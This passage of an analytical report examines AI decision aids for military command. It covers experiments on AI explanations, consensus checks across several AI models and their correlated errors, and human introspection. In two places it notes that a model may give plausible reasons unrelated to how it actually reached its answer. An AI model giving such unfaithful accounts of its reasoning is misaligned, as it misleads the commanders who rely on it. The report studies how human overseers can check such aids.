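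One result concerns transparency in the general sense. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the teammate was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated, which would support giving commanders test results instead of explanations. However, the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the teammate described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and a supplier's exaggerated claim might have had the same effect.

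### Labels that made no measurable difference

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy largely ignored AI advice (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each of the 81 trainees played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past a team member, and could click to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

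The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and a camera or phone in others. Some clips had boxes and labels, right or wrong, like those of an object-recognition program, and the rest had none. The researchers then checked whether each decision complied with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on how often trainees decided correctly. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw for themselves. They did have room to improve. In the set of clips with a rifle or a camera, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held the camera. A correct label could have helped most in the camera clips, but the experiment detected no benefit.

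Dobos and colleagues say one likely reason is that they had warned participants the labels could be wrong. Telling users about a system's limits is a common recommendation, but here it may have led participants to discount the system entirely. With only 81 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The labels showed trainees the software's output, such as a box marked "rifle", but not why it had chosen that word. The trainees could also see the object for themselves, whereas a commander who approves a strike from a summary often cannot. The result probably applies better to a gunner with a clear camera feed than to a brigade headquarters.

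### Advice on plans and crises

Commanders planning an operation may face choices with no single right answer. Two studies come closer to this kind of decision, although neither tested an explanation.

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They gave technology and regional experts a scenario in which China blockaded Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately asked about the system behind the assistant. They would not trust its recommendations without knowing the reasons for them, and they also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room.

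This discussion was not a controlled experiment, since no second group worked through the crisis with a different assistant or with none. It is evidence that experts ask for reasons, but it did not test whether reasons improve their choices. The assistant described the likely consequences of a plan, which did not satisfy the experts because "this plan will probably break the blockade" gives no grounds for believing the prediction. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that questions like these could slow decisions down. They also heard the opposite worry, that people might defer to the system, and one expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

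Asking for reasons takes time, but learning from results can be difficult too. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had people play the commander of a naval force. Every minute for up to seven minutes, the player decided how many of five aircraft would defend a carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, another recommended how many to use for attack, and the player had 30 seconds to respond. Players saw the final score only at the end of each game.

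The 26 players in the analysis often failed to identify which decisions had caused a bad result. They tended to blame one of the advisers, sometimes the wrong one, and then changed parts of their strategy that had little to do with the failure. The sample was small and consisted of civilian video game players, but the problem is familiar in a headquarters, where a plan may fail days after several people and programs have contributed to it.

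Half of the players saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The score measured how strongly the program favoured its chosen move, not the chance that the move was good, so a badly trained adviser could still show high scores. Because Parakh and Feigh combined the groups when they analysed players' behaviour, their finding on blame does not show whether the scores helped.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

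Civilian experiments have tested explanations more directly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct AI advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one written in ordinary language. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers warn against reading this as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

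The overall benefit therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right nine times out of ten, these rates mean that participants would respond correctly to 66.9% of its advice without explanations and 70.9% with them. If the small fall in overriding wrong advice is real, explanations would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than about a third of the time. An AI that is accurate on average could still do that badly in some situations, such as when an enemy has set out decoys. Even with explanations, participants followed more than 60% of the wrong advice.

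The effect also varies with the reader's experience of AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. When the AI was wrong and gave a text explanation, participants with no experience of AI switched to its answer in 73.3% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those with some experience. The experienced group switched more often when the AI was right (51.1%), so they had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad. When the explanation was a bar chart, they switched to the AI's wrong answer in 59.0% of cases.

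This evidence suggests that an explanation format that suits an army's engineers may not suit its commanders. Text explanations need particular care because language models now produce them so easily. A well-written wrong answer could most easily mislead an officer who has never used such a system.

In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the common types of explanation did little for appropriate reliance. They list no effect for showing similar examples, showing which features mattered (as Shapley values do), or displaying the AI's uncertainty. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, however, an agent's reasoning helped people both use good advice and reject bad advice. Explanations can evidently help in some conditions, but a supplier cannot assume that they will.

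Methods that made people think harder had better results. One, cognitive forcing, interrupts the habit of accepting advice, for example by requiring users to decide for themselves before they see it. Another provides a second opinion. In the river example, the planner could record a preferred crossing and the main reason for it before opening the aid's recommendation. This would add little time to planning that lasts for days, but it would use up much of the 72 seconds allowed for a strike decision at the Army's target pace.

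Of the 22 civilian experiments in the review, 20 used novices or paid online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their jobs. An army could test its own staff during an exercise by mixing wrong recommendations in with right ones. Some staffs would see only the recommendation, some would also see the source data, and some would see the system's stated reasons. The organisers would count how often each group accepted and rejected right and wrong recommendations, and record how long each decision took. If the staffs who saw the stated reasons accepted more right and wrong recommendations alike, the reasons would have persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad.

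## Relying on tests and cross-checks instead of explanations

Commanders already trust many things they cannot explain. A pilot relies on an altimeter because technicians have calibrated it, and a patrol follows a search dog because its handler knows how it behaves. Several military writers think trust in AI can similarly rest on good test results, long familiarity, or agreement between separate systems. If they are right, armies could worry less about explanations, which take time to read and sometimes mislead.

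### Handlers and their dogs

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) argues that explanations matter less in military operations than their supporters think. Many weapons that find their own targets contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on signals such as those from an enemy radar. The person who fires it needs to know when it works and when it fails, and training can teach that.

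Wood accepts that some newer systems are black boxes and that explanations help the engineers who build and repair them. He is more doubtful about the value of explanations during an operation. If a system runs without supervision, nobody reads its explanations. If someone supervises it, a short explanation may leave out the factor behind an error, while a full one may take too long to read and require a computer scientist's training. He uses Rudin's near-identical heatmaps to show how a poor explanation can mislead.

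Wood thinks even a good explanation can do harm by making a system look easier to use than it is. An army might assume that soldiers trained on one system can switch to a similar one, or that any attentive person can operate the system. Explainability could then become a "check box" for deployment, and the army might neglect human-machine teaming, which Wood considers more important. He wants soldiers to train closely with a particular system until they can predict how it will behave, and he calls them handlers instead of users.

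Wood's model is the handler of a combat dog, which he illustrates with his own pet, Buddy. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and another that means he is about to roll in something disgusting. He could describe each kind to a stranger, but a description such as "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who does not know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might explain the dog's behaviour better than Wood but predict it less well.

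The example shows that explaining and predicting are different skills, but it is only an analogy. Wood does not compare trained handlers with people who receive explanations. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people made better use of an agent's advice when they saw its reasoning, which suggests that operators can benefit from explanations as well as training.

Wood's historical case is also open to dispute. He blames the *Vincennes* disaster on overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, none of which an explanation would have fixed. Kahn and colleagues say the crew instead rejected a correct identification. If they are right, a one-line reason on the screen might have helped the crew believe the identification.

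### From weapons to plans

Wood writes mainly about weapons and other systems that act, but part of his argument also applies to decision aids that identify objects. An analyst who checks a classifier's labels every day can learn that it confuses water tanks with radars, much as a handler learns a dog's habits. This works because the task recurs often and the analyst soon finds out whether the label was right.

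Planning offers far fewer chances to learn. A brigade commander may order only a few river crossings under fire in a career, and each one shows only what happened at the chosen site. If a commander chooses a northern site over a southern one and the crossing fails, nobody knows whether the southern site would have gone better.

Planning also requires a different kind of predictability. A soldier wants a missile to do exactly what they expect, but a planner who could always predict a decision aid's recommendation would have little reason to ask for it. The planner needs to predict when the recommendation will be bad, which is harder to learn from a few plans.

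The software may also change before users learn how it behaves. Maven's language models, for example, changed within months. In Wood's analogy, this is like giving a handler a different dog. To get the benefits of teaming, an army would have to keep a version in service long enough for users to learn how it behaves, and retrain them when it changed.

### Advice that nobody understands

*Alien Oracles* (2025), by Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, deals directly with advice to commanders. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to produce better strategies than people can, and they expect the most creative ones to be the hardest to understand. An AI that learns by playing against itself is not limited to ideas that people have already had. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake but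 that proved pivotal.

Hill and Blair think that asking such a system for its reasons would help little, because it might produce a comforting story unrelated to its calculations. Commanders would then have to either act on advice they did not understand or reject it and risk defeat by an enemy who used AI more boldly.

They compare this dilemma to the 1863 Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. General Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines and marched between two enemy forces to attack the city from the rear. His subordinate Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

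The comparison does not quite fit. Sherman understood the plan well enough to say what was wrong with it, so he and Grant disagreed about risk, not about what the plan was. A creative plan can be hard to think of and still easy to explain. One famous success is also weak evidence of how often bold plans work. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), a study for the US Army War College, C. Anthony Pfaff suggests that Grant's decision may have been a gamble under political pressure. Pfaff still agrees with Hill and Blair that commanders may increasingly face such choices, and that they need a way to judge them.

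The solution Hill and Blair propose is to compare the outputs of several independently developed AIs, using two automatic gates:

1. Calibration by consensus gives the same problem to several AIs, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. If their answers match closely enough, the recommendation goes to the commander.
2. Calibration by disagreement treats conflicting answers as a warning. People then look for the cause, such as bad data or a bias in one of the models, before anyone acts.

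Both checks come from field artillery. Gunners fire only when independent calculations of the firing data agree within a set tolerance. They also expect the first rounds to miss, so an observer reports where the rounds land and the gunners correct their aim until it is accurate enough to begin the full bombardment.

In the first half of the analogy, comparing calculations catches only the errors they don't share. Two gunners who independently work out the same angle have probably avoided an arithmetic error. But if both started from the same wrong map reference, they will agree on an angle that sends the shells to the wrong place. A tolerance is also easier to set for an angle than for a plan. Two AIs might both choose the northern crossing but disagree about when to cross and where to put the artillery.

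The second half omits that artillery has an observer who can see where a shell fell in relation to the target, while the AIs have no equivalent. When two AIs disagree about what the enemy will do, the staff can see how far apart their answers are but not how far either is from the truth.

### What agreement is worth

The value of the first gate depends heavily on whether the AIs make the same mistakes. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is an enemy command post, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases and all three are right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong is therefore:

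$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.729} \approx 0.14\%$$

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from one shared flaw. On 5% of questions, the flaw makes all three models wrong together. On the other 95%, each model errs independently at a rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The calculation becomes:

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3}{(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3) + 0.95 \times 0.947^3} \approx 5.8\%$$

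| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 808 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 50 |
| Models disagree | 270 | 142 |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

The cross-check still helps in the second case, because a unanimous answer is wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single model's answer. But that is about 43 times the rate there would be if the errors were independent. The staff would have no warning of this, and might take it as a good sign that the models agree on 86% of questions instead of 73%.

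Adding more models would not solve the problem. With ten models and the same shared flaw, about 8.3% of unanimous answers would be wrong. Each extra model can prevent a correct unanimous answer by making its own error, but when the shared flaw takes effect, all the models give the same wrong answer.

The gates would save staff time. At the Army's target of 1,000 decisions an hour, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds for each case if it examined them all, and nearly four and a half minutes if it examined only the 270 in which independent models disagreed. But nobody would examine the unanimous answers, which would include 50 errors an hour with the shared flaw. The law of war also would not allow a commander to skip verifying a target just because three programs agreed about it.

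### Why models make the same mistakes

Studies have found that language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may make the first gate less useful than their accuracy suggests.

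Buying from different suppliers does not guarantee different models either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An army that bought both as a cross-check would in effect get only one opinion.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as 2.2 judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these cases, the judges made the same mistake of seeing contradictions that were not there. A smaller exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that all four models tested failed on the same six of 46 difficult science questions.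 The models tended to give their shared wrong answers with high confidence, so a rule that accepted only confident agreement might not have stopped them.

Choosing models from different families, or product lines, helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

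$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong at a rate of 1% plus 9% multiplied by the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.42, at which both models would be wrong about 3% to 5% of the time. The three-model example implies a correlation of about 0.47, somewhat more pessimistic than these averages.

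When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 in one version of the test. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% in that version, and it rose slightly in another. An army may therefore gain as much from a more accurate second model as from one that differs more from the first.

The form of the question also affects how well cross-checks work. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to questions from the same science test, there were some that every model got wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could have produced a right one. Drafting a plan is more like writing an answer than choosing one from a list, so a gate that works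 for yes-or-no questions may do worse with courses of action.

Military models may also share errors because they draw on the same doctrine, simulators and sensor feeds. In the river example, three AIs that treated the lack of sightings as a sign that no enemy was present would all have recommended the northern site. An enemy with convincing decoys could mislead every model given the same images. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the reliance on similar systems "algorithmic monoculture" and warn that it makes deception and surprise harder to recognise. Giving one model only images and another only radio intercepts would probably make their errors more independent than buying the models from two companies.

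Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that staff can use without knowing the right answer. They ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether the northern route is shorter than the southern one and whether it is longer. If the routes differ in length, a model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, but it takes little enough effort to run during an operation.

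### Testing for rare events and real wars

Shared errors are less worrying if an army can measure them in advance. It can measure a classifier's errors by testing the classifier on thousands of images whose contents are known. Measuring errors is much harder for rare events. To be 95% confident that an aid fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 representative trials without a failure, and no army has records of 300 comparable river crossings against a modern enemy.

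Simulations can supply enough test cases, but the results then depend on the simulator's accuracy. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Engineers can check a simulated missile's flight against real trials, but they can't check a simulated enemy commander's decisions that way.

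A good record can also stop being relevant when conditions change. Probasco and colleagues note that models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In war, an enemy who learns what a system looks for will deliberately try to avoid it. The figures engineers measure may also not be the ones that matter to a commander. Wallin (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that technical performance may not correlate directly with operational performance.

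Even after a battle, the result may not show whether the advice was good, because luck and the enemy's mistakes also affect the outcome. This makes it hard to build the kind of record that Hill and Blair want trust to be based on.

Careful wording can at least show what a test result means. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90% chance of an uprising with one stating that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The second lets the commander see where the number came from. In the river example, "900 successes in 1,000 simulated crossings, with no enemy on the far bank" would be more useful than "0.90", although it is already a small explanation.

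### Pfaff's alternative to reliability

Pfaff thinks reliability is the wrong standard for much of this advice. In a commentary, *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying the type of a vehicle in a photograph, has a right answer, so a record of accuracy is a reasonable basis for trust. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, has no answer that anyone can check in advance.

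High reliability can also be dangerous. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails and gradually lose the skills they need to correct it. A tool that often makes mistakes may be safer because its users stay alert.

For mysteries, Pfaff would judge how well the people, software and procedures together suit the situation. He divides this "fit" into three parts:

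- Representational fit concerns the picture of the battlefield: whether it is accurate, current and intelligible, and whether it shows what the system does not know.
- Inferential fit concerns the hypotheses that people and software form from that picture: whether they account for the evidence, agree with what else is known and help someone decide what to do.
- Adaptive fit concerns feedback: whether the staff and the system revise their view when events contradict it.

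In his example, software detects that enemy armoured vehicles are spread out in a way that suits neither attack nor defence. The staff suggests two explanations, a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defences. The staff then looks for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one or the other. The software flags the odd pattern, and the staff tests its own ideas about the cause instead of accepting or rejecting an answer from the software.

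This approach describes good staff work better than a vote among AIs does, and it would suit brigade planning, which takes days. It is less clear how an army would use it as a standard. Pfaff suggests that staff could score how well competing hypotheses explain the evidence, but he acknowledges that the threshold for action depends partly on how much risk a commander will accept. He does not test whether staffs that score well on his measures make better decisions.

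His comparison with nature is also a problem because a single military error can do irreversible harm. He writes that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive, but a brigade may not survive one disastrous crossing, and an army that hits the wrong building kills the people inside even if it adapts well afterwards.

Pfaff concludes that commanders do not need "total explainability", since they already use tools whose workings they do not fully understand. But his standard requires staff to score how well a hypothesis accounts for the evidence, which they cannot do unless they can see both. They therefore need an argument they can check, even if it does not accurately describe the software's calculations.

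### Limits on when and how to use an aid

Probasco and colleagues assume that technical fixes will remain incomplete, so the more practical measures they propose all concern people and procedures. CSET repeated these measures in its 2025 report.

| Measure | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Conditions for use | The commander authorises an aid for a particular time, place and purpose, and withdraws permission if conditions change |
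| Qualified operators | Operators study the aid's limits and practise with it, and those involved in lethal decisions pass an examination |
| Repeated certification | The unit regularly shows that it can use the aid properly, and shares performance data with specialists |
| A responsible AI officer | One person in the unit teaches others, passes on new information and reports problems |
| Incident records | The unit documents software faults and user mistakes so that others can avoid them |

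The first measure resembles how commanders already tighten or relax rules on the use of weapons. In the river example, the commander could allow the aid to calculate travel times and bridge loads but not to predict the enemy's reaction. The second and third measures would provide much of the familiarity Wood wants without requiring one handler for each system. Probasco and colleagues also recommend publishing some incident reports so that other armed forces can learn from them.

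These measures would be useful whether or not an aid provides explanations, and an army could start most of them with current technology. However, they control only the general use of an aid. A qualified operator in a certified unit can still receive a bad recommendation under approved conditions.

### Where reasons are still necessary

Some faults are hard to find from results alone. Pfaff describes a classifier that seemed good at telling huskies from wolves until researchers found it was relying on snow in the background. More test photographs of the same kind would have confirmed its high score. With an explanation of what the classifier was using, engineers could see which new test to run, in this case one with the snow removed. Wood also values explanations for this kind of work.

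Commanders and their staffs need the AIs' reasons when Hill and Blair's second gate finds a disagreement. Suppose two AIs recommend the northern crossing and a third recommends the southern one. If the staff sees only the three answers, it can start the analysis again or take a majority vote, which would hide that the third AI may well be right. If the staff also sees that the third AI treated the northern bank as unobserved while the others assumed it was empty, it can send a drone to check.

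Tests and votes also cannot determine how much weight a plan should give to competing aims. The southern crossing might delay the brigade by six hours but spare the village on the northern bank from shelling. Three AIs could all recommend the northern crossing because each gave speed far more weight than the villagers' safety, and no record of past accuracy would show whether that was the right choice. The commander has to make that choice, and can do so only if the staff or the software shows what the recommended plan would sacrifice.

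## How well commanders can account for their own decisions

A commander who accepts a six-hour delay to spare a village can give reasons for the decision. Courts and inquiries rely on such explanations, and so does Boothby's suggestion that people can understand and learn from a human error more easily than from an AI's. In *I, Black Box* (2019), Kovite, an Army Reserve lawyer and legal adviser at the American Red Cross, doubts that these explanations are accurate. She was responding to people who wanted AI kept out of lethal decisions because it could not explain itself. She argues that people often don't know why they decided as they did, so human control was never as transparent as its defenders assume. She thinks that if engineers could build AI that explains itself, its decisions might be easier to understand and correct than a soldier's.

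Her hopes for AI depended on DARPA's programme succeeding, and the explanations today's language models give for their answers often leave out what influenced them. Her claim about people is based on two well-known experiments and on studies of patients who had had brain surgery.

### Experiments on mistaken reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 psychology students memorise pairs of words. They chose some pairs to prompt a particular answer later, expecting, for example, that students who had learned "ocean-moon" would be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight prompts worked, and on average they doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Students said they chose Tide because their mothers used it or because they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly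 all of them still remembered them. When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third said yes.

Not all of the other explanations were wrong. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, the word pair made no difference to about half of those who said it, and some of them may have said it because their mothers used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in their studies may often have been right that another cause mattered more.

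In a 1977 study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. The order in which staff present their plans could likewise influence a commander without the commander noticing.

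Kovite's other experiment concerns choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice when they are given something other than what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the switches at the time and no more than 26% by any measure. When they missed a switch, they defended the choice they had not made, with as much detail, emotion and certainty as they showed for their real choices. Some praised features that only the rejected woman had.

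In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), the Swedish team later compared the wording of the explanations and found very few differences between reasons for real choices and reasons for switched ones. Other researchers have repeated the basic result. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants in Singapore noticed 16.9% of switches at the time. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants noticed 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, counting those they mentioned only afterwards.

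However, people may notice a switch and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version with colour photographs and 41 participants, who reported 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pictures, participants correctly identified 83% of the switches they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at those pictures, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who never reported a switch, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway. The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with faces, where 23 participants could later identify only 29% of the switches they had not reported.

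If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the Swedish results suggest, but will fluently justify a decision they don't recognise as their own if they think the situation calls for it. That would still be a problem for an investigator. Wavell Room's *Bullshit & Botshit*, an article by a Royal Navy medical officer, describes a similar habit in headquarters. A staff officer who senses which course of action the commander prefers may emphasise the evidence for it and play down the rest, perhaps without realising.

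Kovite's most extreme example comes from patients whose surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers showed one man's left hemisphere, which handles speech, a picture of a chicken's foot, and his right hemisphere a picture related to snow. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. According to NEJM Clinician, the researcher Michael Gazzaniga has proposed that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of events, even if it gets the reasons wrong. The patient's answer shows that someone can sincerely give a false reason, but it is weak evidence of how often commanders with intact brains do so.

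### When people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it, which gives the right answer when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file and then said how facts such as her good grades or a spilled cup of coffee had affected their opinion of her. For her intelligence, their accounts had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, so their accounts were almost useless. Other women, who had only a short description of each fact, predicted the effects about as well as those who had read the file. The accurate accounts may therefore have come from common knowledge about how people judge intelligence.

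Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their own decisions more accurately where their profession teaches explicit rules and gives feedback on how well they follow them. Officers learn explicit criteria for comparing plans, so they may be able to describe such a comparison fairly well. But Nisbett and Wilson also expected accounts to become less accurate and more stereotyped with time, which is a problem for any tribunal that hears a general's reasons years after a battle.

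Recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two rental homes, or between two films, that differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with weights calculated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted an average of only 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw the same choices, and were paid more for accurate guesses, reached only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their own reasons that others cannot work out from their behaviour.

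This task is more like a staff comparing two crossing sites than the detergent-naming task was. The conditions also favoured accurate self-reports, because the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and every attribute was on the screen. Even so, only 35% to 47% correctly described how they combined the attributes, such as by considering just one and ignoring the rest. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were no more accurate.

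These results are compatible with the older ones because the studies examined different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about factors that people knew they were comparing, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that few people would think to mention. A commander might correctly report giving speed twice as much weight as exposure to artillery, yet not know that the order of the briefing also affected the decision.

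### Decisions made by recognition

Experienced commanders may seldom make decisions by comparing options. In the 1980s, the American psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders made decisions at the scene of a fire and found that most did not choose between alternatives. He used their accounts to develop the recognition-primed decision model, which researchers have since applied to military command.

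In this model, a commander recognises a situation as a familiar type and so has a sense of which details matter, what will happen next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works. The commander imagines carrying out that action and orders it if no serious problem comes to mind. Otherwise, the commander adjusts the action or considers another. If events do not go as expected, the commander reconsiders what type of situation it is. For example, a commander looking at the northern crossing might picture vehicles stuck under fire on its single exit road, and turn to the southern site without scoring either site.

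The Army's seven-step planning process requires a formal comparison of courses of action, but doctrine also allows commanders to use intuition. The US Army's planning handbook says that when time is severely limited, a commander can have the staff develop only one course of action, a choice it describes as "often intuitive, relying on the commander's experience and judgment". Intuition also seems to matter when there is more time. Sjøgren (2022) interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, and concluded that commanders make key planning decisions through professional judgment, discretion and intuition. If a commander has already settled on the southern site, the staff may fill in the comparison table to match. The record would then look complete but would not accurately show how the commander decided.

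Klein's best-known case suggests what a better account could include. A fire lieutenant took his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a kitchen fire. He sensed that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, shortly before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but when Klein questioned him, he recalled signs that did not fit a kitchen fire. The room had been too hot and too quiet, and the water had had little effect on the flames.

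His second explanation is much more useful because it tells other firefighters what to look for. It is probably also closer to the truth, but no one can be sure, because he already knew about the basement when he gave it and may have remembered the details that made sense in hindsight. Commanders can often report what they noticed, what they expected and what surprised them, but they can't observe how their brains turned these details into a feeling of danger, just as a classifier's user can't see why it chose a label. Their explanation of an intuitive decision can therefore be partly faithful, and it is more credible if they give it before anyone knows the outcome.

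The intuition itself may still be unsound. Kahneman and Klein (2009), who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded that it becomes skilled only through practice in a sufficiently regular environment. Fire commanders get more of that practice fighting fires than brigade commanders get crossing rivers under attack.

### Working out what the enemy is doing

An enemy may deliberately create a situation that looks familiar but is not. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that decisions in war therefore require abduction (reasoning from the evidence to the explanation that would best account for it) and not just induction (extending a pattern from past cases to a new one).

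Suppose the enemy guns opposite the southern crossing stop firing, but the brigade's scouts report that supply trucks still visit the position every night. In most earlier battles, guns that fell silent had moved away, so by induction these guns have probably gone too. The commander instead asks what would explain both facts, and concludes that the guns are still there and the gunners are holding their fire until the brigade is in the water. This abductive inference could still be wrong, because the trucks might be taking away ammunition that the gunners left behind.

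Hunter and Bowen argue that machine learning is inductive and that neither more data nor more computing power will make it capable of abduction. Current language models are hard to reconcile with this claim, since they can propose several explanations for an odd set of facts and compare them with the evidence. The concept of abduction still helps in judging a commander's account. The commander can list the explanations they considered and the facts for and against each. They may not know why they thought of an ambush but not of the abandoned ammunition. But another officer reading the list can notice the missing explanation and ask the scouts whether the trucks arrive full or empty.

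### Two mistaken strikes and a false alarm

Kovite uses two American strikes in Afghanistan to show the harm caused by poor insight into one's own reasoning. The first, in 2011, comes from a report by the research organisation CNA. US soldiers thought they saw men digging and moving rocks to build a fighting position, at least one with a weapon slung across his back. Their commander called in air support and authorised an attack in self-defence. The people they had seen were girls cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

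The enemy had attacked the soldiers in that area every day for the previous week. Kovite thinks that the soldiers gave these attacks too much weight, and that being on edge made them more likely to see signs of danger. She believes an algorithm using longer-term data would have judged the threat more accurately. She may be right, but this is an outsider's theory about what would plausibly cause such a mistake, and Nisbett and Wilson found that kind of reasoning unreliable. A week of attacks was also evidence that the area was dangerous.

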